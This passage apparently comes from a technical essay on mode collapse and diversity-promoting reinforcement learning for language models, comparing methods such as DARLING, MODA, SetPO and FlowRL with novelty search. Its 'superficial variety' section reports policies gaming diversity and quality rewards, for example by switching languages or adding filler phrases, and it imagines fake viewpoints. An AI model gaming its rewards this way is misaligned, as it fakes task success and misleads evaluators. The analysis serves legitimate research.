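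Wang and colleagues then trained a tiny transformer on a random network of 100 points. They counted the distinct correct routes in 100 samples for each pair of endpoints. The number kept falling after the model had reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, and by the end the model gave one route per pair. Accuracy on new pairs fell as variety disappeared.

The theorem is about a basic algorithm that reinforces every correct answer. Under GRPO, a group of responses with equal rewards leaves the policy unchanged, so the drift stops once every response is correct. But when only some responses in a group are correct, the correct answers that were sampled gain probability and other correct answers don't. Luck in sampling could explain why the runs with 1 and 2 didn't all settle on the same number.

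A KL penalty counteracts the drift by pulling the policy back towards the starting model. Wang and colleagues found that this preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy, because the penalty keeps a rare valid step from becoming common as well as from vanishing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the penalty as opposing collapse without removing its cause, and as preventing collapse only when carefully tuned.

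### When the model can't copy the target

Mode-seeking becomes a concern again if the policy can't represent the target. Dymetman (2026) studied this in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* for rewards of 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). He proved that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches what he calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its invalid responses removed and the probabilities of the rest rescaled to sum to 1. If a starting model gives three valid answers 10%, 22% and 18% of the time and invalid ones the other half, the filtered model gives the valid ones 20%, 44% and 36% of the time. It still gives all three answers, so reaching the optimum would not by itself reduce the policy to one.

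A language model writes one word at a time, and may be unable to give all the valid responses in the right proportions. Memorizing one valid response is much easier. When β is small, the objective is higher for whichever policy gives valid responses more often, almost regardless of variety. Dymetman compares a policy that gives valid responses 93% of the time, in nearly ideal proportions, with one that gives valid responses 98% of the time but repeats a single answer 88% of the time. The second policy scores higher when β is below a certain value.

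He illustrated the danger with three-digit sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, which count as valid if the first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are valid. The policy's only input is the digit it has just written, so it has no record of the first digit when it writes the third. Repeating the same digit is one safe strategy. At a β of 0.2, the trained policy gave 000, 111 or 222 in 97% of cases, and at 0.1 it gave 000 alone in 97%. Better policies were available to the same model, including one only a little over half as far from the filtered model.

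Dymetman recommends minimizing forward KL to the filtered model as an alternative. In this example, the policy that does so gives valid answers only about 39% of the time, barely above the starting model's 35%. It preserves variety mainly by continuing to give invalid answers, which could be a very bad tradeoff for a model that answers the public's questions.

Dymetman calls the link between small β and collapse a qualitative prediction, "not a formal guarantee". A real language model is far more capable than one that remembers a single digit, and nobody has measured how closely such a model could copy a filtered version of itself. A more flexible policy that could represent the filtered model also collapsed at small β when training began from the starting model. Dymetman computed every update exactly, so random sampling can't have caused the collapse. Starting from a policy trained with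 a larger β greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the order of training matters as well as the objective.

GX-Chen and colleagues better explain why small reward gaps and initially rare answers lead to a narrow policy. Their explanation is incomplete for answers with equal rewards, because real runs often drop some of these answers even though the optimum keeps them all. Chance probably contributes to this narrowing, as does reverse KL if the model can't reach the target distribution.

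### Raters who prefer familiar text

In RLHF, the reward itself may also be biased, because it reflects people's preferences and people may give higher ratings to text that sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this tendency typicality bias and argue that it is a fundamental cause of collapse. They cite psychological research in which people tended to like things they had encountered before and to judge statements that were easy to process as more truthful.

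To see what the bias would do, suppose that the reward is a response's true quality plus a bonus for being typical, with α as the strength of the bonus:

$$R(y) = R_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The starting model's probability for a response serves here as the measure of how typical it is. Substituting this reward into the earlier solution gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}\; e^{R_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

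The starting probability now has an exponent greater than 1, so when two answers are equally good, the one that started out more likely increases its lead. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and odds of 9:1 become 81:1. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the same odds become 729:1. Weakening the KL penalty increases the lead further, because a smaller β raises the exponent.

The evidence in *Verbalized Sampling* comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Within these pairs, the response with the higher per-token probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, and such a result would be very unlikely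 without a real association.

The association is well supported, but its cause is less certain. Two responses can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and a base model may well assign higher probability to good writing. Some of what Zhang and colleagues call bias could therefore be a reasonable preference. The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because they are based on average probability per token and one rating scale, while the formula needs the probability of a whole response and the scale of the reward. HelpSteer consists of general requests, not contested questions, so the previous section's finding that automatic evaluators preferred common arguments to unique ones is more direct evidence of a similar bias about viewpoints.

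If raters are biased toward conventional text, better reward models won't remove that bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that a reward model that perfectly predicted raters' preferences would reproduce the bias, and that collecting more ratings wouldn't help. It also found that training by imitation has no built-in tendency to collapse. Depending on the model and the data, the outputs were either less or more varied than the training examples.

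A coverage reward largely avoids this route because it doesn't depend on what raters like. The bias can still enter through the starting model. Fu and colleagues first trained their policy to imitate examples from Qwen3-14B, which was presumably trained partly on preferences. Any familiar viewpoints that Qwen3-14B overproduced would have been common from the start, and giving two responses the same reward doesn't change their relative probability.

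### When one response holds several views

In the examples so far, each response held one view, so losing a response meant losing a view. An OP-GRPO response holds many views, so a person who asks once may lose nothing if the next person gets the same text.

But a policy that settles on a few responses also settles on the viewpoints in them. The formula shows how much the list affects that choice. Suppose the starting model gives four kinds of response in the shares below, and OP-GRPO's scoring applies with a perfect matcher and a β of 0.1. The last two columns give the best policy when the residents' vote is missing from the list, and when somebody has added it as a sixth entry:

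| Response | Starting model | Vote not on the list | Vote on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four of the original viewpoints | 8% | 55% | 10% |
| The same four, plus the residents' vote | 2% | 14% | 49% |
| Three of the original viewpoints | 60% | 21% | 4% |
| The same three, plus the residents' vote | 30% | 10% | 37% |
| **Any response with the vote** | **32%** | **24%** | **86%** |

With the same starting model and penalty, adding one line to the reference set raises the share of responses that mention the vote from 24% to 86%.

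When the vote isn't on the list, the share of responses that mention it falls from 32% to 24%, even though the reward never penalizes it. The starting model tended to mention the vote in place of a fourth listed viewpoint, so most responses that included it scored lower. As β approaches zero, the share falls to 20%, which is its share among the starting model's highest-scoring responses. An unlisted viewpoint that tends to appear alongside many listed ones would become more common.

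These percentages assume that the policy keeps producing a mixture of responses. If it drifts towards a single response, the vote will appear in every answer or in none, and probably in none, given the 20% share. In that case, nobody who asks the model would read about the vote, whereas about a third would have before training.

Collapse during training can also keep listed views out of the answers. As the samples in a group become more alike, the policy tries fewer combinations, and a viewpoint that hasn't appeared yet becomes less likely to appear. Suppose the starting model mentions the residents' vote once in a million responses. If the vote is on the list and β is 0.01, the policy given by the formula would mention it in nearly every answer, but a model that never samples the vote during training would not learn to mention it.

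## Can training reward variety without a list?

A diversity reward counteracts this narrowing, but it can reward the canoes as much as the residents' vote. Researchers therefore combine the diversity reward with a quality score, often from a reward model that predicts people's preferences. Their methods differ mainly in how they combine the two.

### Multiplying quality by distinctness

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply them. In their method, DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and a classifier decides for every pair whether the two responses mean the same thing. A response's distinctness, $d_i$, is the share of the other responses that differ from it. With $q_i$ as its quality score, the reward is

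$$R_i = q_i \times d_i$$

Suppose the policy writes four responses about car-free streets. Three argue for expansion because the air will be cleaner, and the fourth proposes either the residents' vote or the canoes. Each of the first three differs from only one of the other three responses, so its distinctness is 1/3. The fourth differs from all three, so its distinctness is 1. Let the quality score be 0.8 for a sensible response and 0.2 for the canoes. The table compares DARLING's rule with adding quality and distinctness. The advantage here is the reward minus the group's average reward.

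| Fourth response | Rule | Reward for each of the three | Reward for the fourth | Advantage of the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents' vote | Multiply | 0.27 | 0.80 | +0.40 |
| Residents' vote | Add | 1.13 | 1.80 | +0.50 |
| Canoes | Multiply | 0.27 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Canoes | Add | 1.13 | 1.20 | +0.05 |

Both rules make the residents' vote more likely. Addition also makes the canoes more likely, because their distinctness makes up for their poor quality, while multiplication makes them slightly less likely.

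This protection weakens as the group grows. With eight responses per prompt, the number DARLING used for chat, seven identical answers would each have a distinctness of 1/7 and a reward of 0.11. The canoes, at 0.20, would score higher. A lone response needs only a little more than a seventh of the quality of seven identical ones to earn a higher reward. The rule is much safer in mathematics, where a program gives wrong answers a quality of zero, so being distinct can't raise their reward.

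Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would turn the canoes' +0.05 under addition into +1.73, the same as the vote's advantage. Li and colleagues leave out this division, and in their test on open-ended prompts, removing it raised the number of distinct answers per prompt from 3.35 to 5.49.

In their comparison, addition did nearly as well as multiplication. It produced 5.23 distinct answers and had a win rate of 53.2%, against 55.2% for multiplication. But they had first rescaled quality and distinctness to have the same mean and spread. If they rescaled within each group, the canoes' low quality and high distinctness cancel out exactly in the example above. The weight on each part may therefore matter more than whether the program adds or multiplies them.

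The main experiments started from two Llama models and used 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The win rates below are corrected for length and come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares responses. The last column gives the number of distinct answers per prompt on NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended requests.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
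| Trained on quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| Trained with DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| Trained on quality only | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| Trained with DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING improved quality more than training on quality alone did, and the 70-billion-parameter model ended with more variety than it started with. In competition mathematics, DARLING raised the chance of solving a problem in one attempt by 3.5 percentage points over GRPO for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter model. It raised the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively. Trying more approaches during training probably helps the model find better ones.

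The NoveltyBench result calls for some caution because Li and colleagues trained DARLING's chat classifier on the same human-labeled pairs as the benchmark's classifier. The test therefore measures almost exactly what the training rewarded. The win rates don't have this problem, but on one set of hard prompts DARLING scored slightly below quality-only training (31.1% against 33.9%, with overlapping margins of error).

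In one published example, a user asked for a single shop to try first for a leather wallet. The larger Llama model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with DARLING, it suggested Fossil, Bellroy, Coach, and then Bellroy again for different reasons. All four new answers included a long justification, even though the user had asked not to hear the model's thought process.

### Choosing rare but good examples

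An earlier method keeps quality and rarity separate. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. The usual pair is the best and worst response in a pool. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose the pair differently:

1. Sample a pool of responses and score their quality.
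2. Put responses near the top score in one set and responses near the bottom score in another. A setting called ρ determines how near, as a percentage of the range between the two scores.
3. Prefer the most unusual response in the top set, and reject the least unusual one in the bottom set.
4. Train on that pair with ordinary DPO.

In the same example with ρ at 30%, if the fourth response is the one about canoes, the top set includes scores of at least 0.62 and the bottom set includes scores of at most 0.38. The canoe response is the only one in the bottom set, so training rejects it however unusual it is. If the fourth response is the residents' vote, all four responses score 0.8 and belong to both sets. Training then prefers the vote and rejects one of the three repeated answers.

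Rarity can't make up for a quality score outside the top set, so this is a stronger safeguard than multiplying quality by rarity. But the cutoff depends on the pool, so if every response in it is poor, the method favors the most unusual of the least bad ones.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of rarity: low probability under the policy, infrequent words, and a language model's judgment. In their first task, the model invented people, giving each a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama 8B named more than 10% of them Astrid. Variety was measured as the number of different values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over the three attributes. It was 24.1% before training, 8.5% after ordinary DPO and 54.1% after the new method. Both methods trained online, on samples from the current policy. The paper reports the 45.6-point gain over DPO as 45.6%. Average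 quality was about the same.

On a second task, listing five words for a story with a given title, the method with ρ at 30% produced 74.6% more variety than DPO and 6.4% lower quality. When an untrained Llama model turned those words into one-paragraph stories, the advantage in distinct words shrank to 15%. This suggests that much of the variety in a short output can disappear when a model expands it into a longer text. A gain in distinct names or words is also weak evidence of more varied viewpoints, since the same argument can be worded in many ways.

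### Crediting what a response adds to the set

Another approach asks how varied the group would be without a particular response. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SetPO*, first calculate each response's average similarity to the others, $m_i$, which ranges from 0 to 1. The diversity of a set $S$ is then

$$D(S) = -\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \log(1 + m_i)$$

and a response's credit is the difference it makes:

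$$s_i = D(S) - D(S \text{ without } i)$$

Suppose similarity is 1 for responses with the same view and 0 otherwise. In the group of four, each of the three repeated responses has an average similarity of 2/3 and the odd one has 0, so the set's diversity is −0.38. Removing the odd response lowers diversity to −0.69, while removing a repeated one raises it to −0.27. The odd response therefore gets +0.31 and each repeated one gets −0.11.

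SetPO multiplies this credit by a coefficient λ and adds it to the ordinary GRPO advantage. The credit does not depend on quality. With the quality scores used earlier, the canoes' ordinary advantage is −1.73, so they become more likely only if λ is above about 5.6. The danger is greater when all the responses in a group are equally bad, because their ordinary advantages are then zero and the policy learns to favor the most unusual one. The same effect is useful when the responses are all equally good, because training can spread probability among them, whereas GRPO alone would provide no training signal.

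Li and colleagues tested SetPO on mathematics and number puzzles. Adding it to GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2% to 52.8%. Adding it to DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, raised accuracy less, from 51.7% to 53.8%. In Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target, the model found at least two different solutions to 415 puzzles, up from 351 with GRPO. For those puzzles, the average number of solutions rose from 2.3 to 3.5.

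d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, used five kinds of task in which a program can tell which solution a model has found. SetPO was one of eight methods that did worse on both accuracy and variety than their own, which keeps an example of each correct solution and trains on it again. That comparison used a model with only half a billion parameters, but the underlying problem also affects frontier models. GPT-5.6 Sol answered all 1,024 samples for a set of graph-coloring problems correctly, yet eight attempts at the same problem gave an average of only 1.16 different colorings.

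### Giving the model numbered roles

The methods above try to make one policy more varied every time it answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead introduces MODA, which tells the policy "You are role 1", "You are role 2" and so on up to six. The roles have no descriptions. The policy writes one response in each role, and the reward encourages the roles to differ:

$$R_i = \lambda_q\, q_i + \lambda_d\, g_i\, d_i - \text{penalties}$$

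Here $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_d$ are weights, and $g_i$ is a quality gate, equal to 1 if the response passes a minimum standard and 0 otherwise. The diversity score $d_i$ is the response's distance from its *nearest* neighbor in the group. If the responses from two roles both propose canoes, each has a close neighbor and so gets a low diversity score, even when the other four responses are very different.

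To set the gate, the program scores five responses from the frozen starting model. The threshold is the lowest score plus a fraction of the gap between the average and the highest. If the lowest is 0.4, the average 0.6 and the highest 0.8, the threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The canoes, at 0.2, get no diversity credit, no matter how large the group is. The gate is still fairly lenient, since a response may only have to score slightly higher than the worst of the five.

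*Forty Shades of Blue* evaluates MODA on creative writing and scientific ideas. In 100 answers to a request for a shade of blue, MODA gave 40 different shades, 122% more than Qwen3-8B before training. On varied open-ended prompts, the average distance between responses rose from 0.13 to 0.48, compared with 0.27 for Diverse Preference Optimization and about 0.2 for DARLING. The comparison favors MODA because all of the models received role numbers during the test but only MODA had learned to use them. The distance measure is also similar to the one in MODA's reward.

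MODA's average on seven tests of general ability rose from 62.9% to 73.2%, so its variety did not weaken these skills. However, on proposals for new scientific papers, MODA was less varied than either competitor. When the model could reason before answering, MODA tripled its variety on NoveltyBench, but the quality score fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

For a contested question, an application could use all six roles and show the responses together, so that someone who asks once sees the variety. It could leave the roles out when a question has one answer. But *Forty Shades of Blue* acknowledges that the starting model limits how much variety MODA can achieve.

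### Matching a distribution

Instead of adding a bonus for being different, researchers can change the target, so that good responses keep a share of the probability. *FlowRL* (2025) takes this approach. In the form given by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, its target is

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{R(y)/T}}{Z}$$

where $T$ controls how strongly higher rewards attract probability and $Z$, which a part of the system learns to estimate, makes the probabilities sum to 1. Unlike the target under a KL penalty, this one doesn't include the starting model's probabilities. Two responses with equal rewards would therefore have equal shares, even if one had started out nine times as likely. Training minimizes reverse KL to the target, so FlowRL can still settle on a few answers if the policy can't reach it.

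*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces DMPO, which applies the same formula only to the responses in the current group. DMPO squares the difference between each response's target share and its share under the policy, then adds the average of these squares to the ordinary GRPO loss. Li and colleagues wanted to approximate forward KL, but they used squared differences because forward KL can produce unstable updates when the policy gives a response almost no probability.

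In the car-free streets group with the residents' vote, the four responses have equal rewards, so each has a target share of 25%. Three of them express the same view, so that view's total share is 75%. The method therefore balances *texts* rather than viewpoints, and a view that the policy samples often keeps a large share. If the fourth response is instead the one about canoes, and $T$ is 1, which is within the range that worked best for DMPO, its target share is about 15%. The GRPO part of the loss lowers that share, but the matching part alone would preserve a substantial amount of nonsense.

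*FlowRL* reports average improvements on mathematics of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, an older reward-maximizing method. It also reports better results on code. Li and colleagues did not reproduce the advantage over GRPO. On six mathematics benchmarks, they measured 40.2% for FlowRL, 42.5% for GRPO and 44.5% for DMPO. On optimization puzzles presented as pictures, FlowRL's solutions reached 38.9% of a standard solver's quality, GRPO's 38.4% and DMPO's 43.1%. With only the matching loss, DMPO scored 38.5%, so its gain depends on combining the two losses. Like the earlier figures, these measure the quality of solutions rather than their variety.

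### Variety that is only superficial

A policy can increase its diversity reward without producing new ideas. Li and colleagues showed this with a version of DARLING that measured distinctness by the share of four-word sequences found in no other response. On mathematics problems, the policy often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was. Its single-attempt accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on correctness alone and 26.9% for ordinary DARLING. In chat, the win rate was barely lower, but the number of distinct answers was 3.6 instead of 5.5.

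DARLING's defense is to judge meaning rather than wording. MODA relies on the quality gate and on penalties for excessive length, the wrong language, and mentioning the role number. Without the language penalty, quality fell in some runs because the model mixed languages. The gate also mattered, since a version trained on diversity alone was the most varied but its accuracy collapsed when it used the roles. Adding weighted quality and diversity scores instead gave little variety when the diversity weight was low and reduced accuracy when it was higher. DARLING had found addition nearly as good as multiplication, probably because it rescaled the two scores first.

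These defenses don't catch everything. One MODA model learned to begin answers with needless phrases such as "As a model" because the quality model scored long answers higher. Removing these phrases raised its quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below its score of 4.14 before training.

A policy rewarded for varied opinions could cheat in subtler ways. It could make the same argument about cleaner air in the name of a cyclist, a parent and a doctor, and a classifier might count three views. It could also invent a position that nobody holds and argue for it fluently. Penalties for length and language would not detect either problem, so the quality score would have to detect both.

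That score may also be too low for a good but unfamiliar view. The example assumed that the residents' vote and the case for cleaner air both score 0.8, but Kim and colleagues found that automatic evaluators tend to prefer common arguments to unique ones. If the vote scored only 0.25 because it was unfamiliar, DARLING would discourage it, MODA's gate would deny it diversity credit, and Diverse Preference Optimization would reject it as it rejects the canoes. Training without a list can therefore still discourage unlisted views if the quality model favors familiar opinions.

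### Do moral questions need a diversity reward?

Most of these experiments used mathematics, puzzles or creative writing. A program can confirm that an unusual answer in mathematics is right, and an odd idea in fiction usually does little harm. On a contested question, a program can't confirm that an unusual view is right, and an odd view is more likely to do harm.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to contested questions by training models on moral dilemmas from MoReBench. They expected distribution matching to do better than reward maximization because a dilemma can have several defensible answers, but it didn't. Each dilemma in MoReBench has a human-written rubric, which is a weighted list of things a response should or should not do. One part of the benchmark contains practical dilemmas, and the other requires reasoning within a particular theory, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics.

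The reward, which ranges from −1 to 1, is the weighted share of desirable criteria that a response meets minus the weighted share of undesirable criteria it meets. Suppose the desirable criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, and a response meets the first two. Its reward is 5/6, or less if it also meets any undesirable criteria.

Calling GPT-5 for every judgment would have cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter judge to imitate it. The judge agreed with GPT-5 87% of the time on the practical dilemmas but only 69% on the theory questions. They then trained two models with four reward-maximizing methods and with FlowRL. The table gives the average score of a single response:

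| Method | Dilemmas, Qwen 7B | Dilemmas, Llama 8B | Theory, Qwen 7B | Theory, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment tasks do not inherently need algorithms that preserve diversity. The table supports a narrower claim, because although DAPO beat FlowRL in every column, FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column and REINFORCE++ in three of the four. DAPO also takes some account of variety. According to *SetPO*, one of DAPO's changes to GRPO lets low-probability words gain probability more easily, in order to counteract a loss of randomness.

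The scores also don't measure whether a model gives varied answers. Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of eight samples, so a model that repeated one excellent response would score as well as one that gave eight different responses of the same quality. Their comparison shows that FlowRL was not the best way to raise rubric scores, but it doesn't show whether FlowRL preserved more viewpoints.

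They looked at variety in two other ways. First, they took 500 high-scoring responses to each question, converted them to vectors, and plotted them in two dimensions. In the six cases shown, the responses to mathematics problems spread over several clusters, while those to moral dilemmas mostly formed one. Second, they compared six responses, two each from FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++, to a dilemma about a fashion blogger. A brand has offered her career opportunities in return for a positive review of a dress she thinks is poor. All six responses weighed honesty against her career, then advised an honest but constructive review and a private message to the brand.

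Their explanation is that good moral answers cluster around a few appropriate approaches, so a method that seeks one peak loses little. This is plausible in the blogger's case, since most people might well accept the compromise, and a dilemma with an attractive compromise may not be very contested.

The rubric could also have created the cluster. A response has to mention the rubric's considerations to score highly, so high-scoring responses will resemble one another. A new consideration adds nothing to the score, just as an unlisted view adds nothing under OP-GRPO. MoReBench allows different final recommendations, so its rubrics are less restrictive than a list of positions. But a response that relied on an unlisted reason would still lose points for each listed consideration it left out. If a viewpoint includes its central reasons, this scoring strongly favors similar viewpoints.

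The plots don't show which of these explanations is correct. They include only responses that the rubric scored highly, so defensible answers that the rubric scored too low would not appear. The embedding model may also place opposite opinions about the same dilemma close together. And all three trained models could have inherited the same compromise from their starting models, which would make even the blogger responses look alike even if the rubric had no effect.

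I find the rubric explanation at least as likely as the one about morality, and a later account of what appears to be the same study is consistent with it. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* states that the results "do not imply that diversity is unimportant in alignment" and that the need for it depends on the rewards the evaluator produces. A direct test would be to have people with different moral views write answers they could defend, then score those answers with the rubric. High scores for thoughtful answers from several moral traditions would suggest that the narrow cluster comes from the models, while high scores for only one kind would point to the rubric.

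## What did novelty search show, and does it apply to opinions?

Most of the diversity rewards in the previous section used a quality score to filter out answers that were different but bad. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, didn't use one. Their method, novelty search, rewards a simulated robot only for doing something that earlier robots haven't done. In a difficult maze, it reached the goal far more often than a search that rewarded getting closer to the goal. This is a strong argument for rewarding novelty, but it applies to opinions only if the reasons it worked in a maze also hold for arguments.

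### How novelty search works

Novelty search is a variant of an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, which in this case are small neural networks that each steer a robot. It scores them, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. The score normally measures progress toward a goal. Novelty search replaces it with a score that the program works out as follows:

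1. Run the candidate and record its behavior as a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the two coordinates of the place where it stopped.
2. Measure how far this behavior is from those of the current population and from an archive of past behaviors that were new when they first appeared.
3. Take the average distance to the $k$ nearest ones.

If $d_1, d_2, \dots, d_k$ are the distances from a behavior to its $k$ nearest neighbors, its novelty is

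$$\text{novelty} = \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_k}{k}$$

Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15, but suppose it is 3. If a robot stops in a crowded corner and its nearest neighbors are 1, 2 and 3 units away, it scores 2, the average of those distances. If it stops in an unexplored passage and its nearest neighbors are 20, 25 and 30 units away, it scores 25. As more robots stop in that passage, the score for stopping there falls.

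The program adds a behavior to the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. It lowers the threshold by 5% after 2,500 evaluations without an addition, and raises it by 20% if it adds more than four behaviors in that time.

Like a reference set, the archive is a list, but matching an entry lowers the score instead of raising it, and anything new enough becomes an entry. The archive also provides a longer memory than DARLING, which could give a canoe proposal full marks for distinctness in one group after another. With an archive, a canoe proposal's novelty would fall as similar proposals accumulated, and the reward would start to favor hot-air balloons. However, a nonsensical proposal could still score well if it differed enough from the archive's entries.

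### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley designed two mazes with dead ends that come close to the goal. They compared novelty search with random selection and with a goal-directed search that scored each robot by how close to the goal it stopped. They ran each method 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run. A run succeeded if a robot stopped within five units of the goal.

| Method | Medium maze | Average evaluations | Hard maze | Average evaluations |
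|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 | 35,109 |
| Goal-directed search | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 | – |
| Random selection | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 | – |

In the hard maze, the only route to the goal first leads away from it. A robot stuck in a dead end near the goal therefore scores higher than one partway along the real route, and goal-directed search keeps copying the stuck one. Lehman and Stanley call such a goal deceptive. Novelty search stops favoring the dead end once a few robots have stopped there. It rewards a robot for getting around a new corner, and a slightly altered copy of that robot may get around the next one. Lehman and Stanley call these intermediate behaviors stepping stones.

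Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, also tried novelty search on a two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. At first, the robot was rewarded just for falling over in a new way. Over 50 runs, robots trained with novelty search walked an average of 4.04 meters in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 meters for those trained with goal-directed search. The best novelty search robot walked 13.7 meters, compared with 6.8 meters for the best goal-directed one.

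Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It has no tendency to refine a solution after finding one, and they chose problems where rewarding progress toward the obvious goal misleads the search. The program still needed the goal, but only to check each robot and stop the search when one had succeeded.

### A maze without outer walls

*Abandoning Objectives* also tested what happens when the space of behaviors has no limits. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so robots could wander into the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal-directed search in 2 of 100. A robot could earn a high novelty score by leaving the maze in a slightly different direction from the others, without navigating any better.

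The open maze caused trouble because it offered an endless supply of easy novelty. Long descriptions of behavior did not cause the same trouble. In the walled maze, performance did not drop significantly when the program recorded a robot's position 200 times instead of once, which made each behavior a list of 400 numbers. Very coarse descriptions also worked. When the program divided the maze into just 16 squares and counted all robots in a square as the same, the search took about three times as long but still found the goal.

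Novelty search did much worse with one kind of coarse description. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots in different parts of the maze counted as identical if they were equally far from the goal, so the program could treat a useful new position as one it had already found.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, explain this in terms of what a candidate's descendants are likely to achieve. Treating two candidates as the same saves effort if their descendants have similar prospects, but it can hide a promising candidate if the prospects differ. The designer therefore has to know in advance which features of behavior matter, though not how they matter. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with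 Interactive Evolution* (2012) says the most challenging part of the method is describing behaviors so that a program can compare them.

Doncieux and colleagues (2019) argue in *Novelty search* that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the behavior space. They checked their theoretical model against one classic experiment. Sampling behaviors this way is useful in robotics because a designer can't pick a behavior directly and has to find a network that produces it.

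For opinions, uniform sampling would give perfect coverage but low validity. If all possible answers about car-free streets were divided into 1,000 equal regions, 20 of which contained defensible views, a uniform search would eventually reach all 20, but its validity would be only 0.02. A language model would do better because it starts from sensible text and a KL penalty can keep it there, but this advantage doesn't come from the reward for novelty.

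### Adding quality back

Researchers soon added constraints that keep some of the freedom of novelty search while discouraging useless behavior. The simplest is a minimal criterion, which sets a candidate's novelty to zero if it fails a basic standard. In the open maze, for example, the robot might have to stop inside the maze. Kistemaker and Whiteson report that such a criterion can speed up the search by shrinking the behavior space. But if every candidate fails, all scores are zero and the program has no basis for choosing among them.

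MODA's quality gate is a minimal criterion for text. It works poorly if the judge scores the residents' vote only slightly higher than the canoes, because the gate then accepts both or rejects both if the threshold is slightly off.

Local competition, a different kind of constraint, compares a candidate's performance only with that of its nearest neighbors in behavior space, so a slow but unusual robot doesn't have to outrun a fast, ordinary one. *Evolve to Inspire* (2025), which applies novelty search to image generation, describes local competition as a way to balance novelty with performance.

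Local competition could reduce the damage from a judge's preference for familiar arguments. An argument for the residents' vote would compete only with other arguments for such a vote, which the judge would presumably mark down about equally. This could improve each kind of argument, but it wouldn't filter out the kinds that aren't worth having, since the best argument for canoes would also win against the other arguments for canoes.

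MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, makes this competition explicit. The designer chooses one or more traits, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their range into the cells of a grid. The program then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random solution from the grid.
2. Change it to make a new one.
3. Measure the new solution's quality and traits.
4. Put it in the cell for those traits if the cell is empty or the current occupant is worse.

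The output is a grid of solutions, each the best found for its cell. Researchers call such methods quality-diversity algorithms and usually evaluate them by adding up the quality of all the solutions in the grid.

### From robots to text

A program can measure the weight of a simulated robot more easily than the tone of an essay. In *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023) had a language model judge qualities such as tone. This was an early application of MAP-Elites to prose, and one of the tasks was to write opinions about eating vegetables and plant-based foods.

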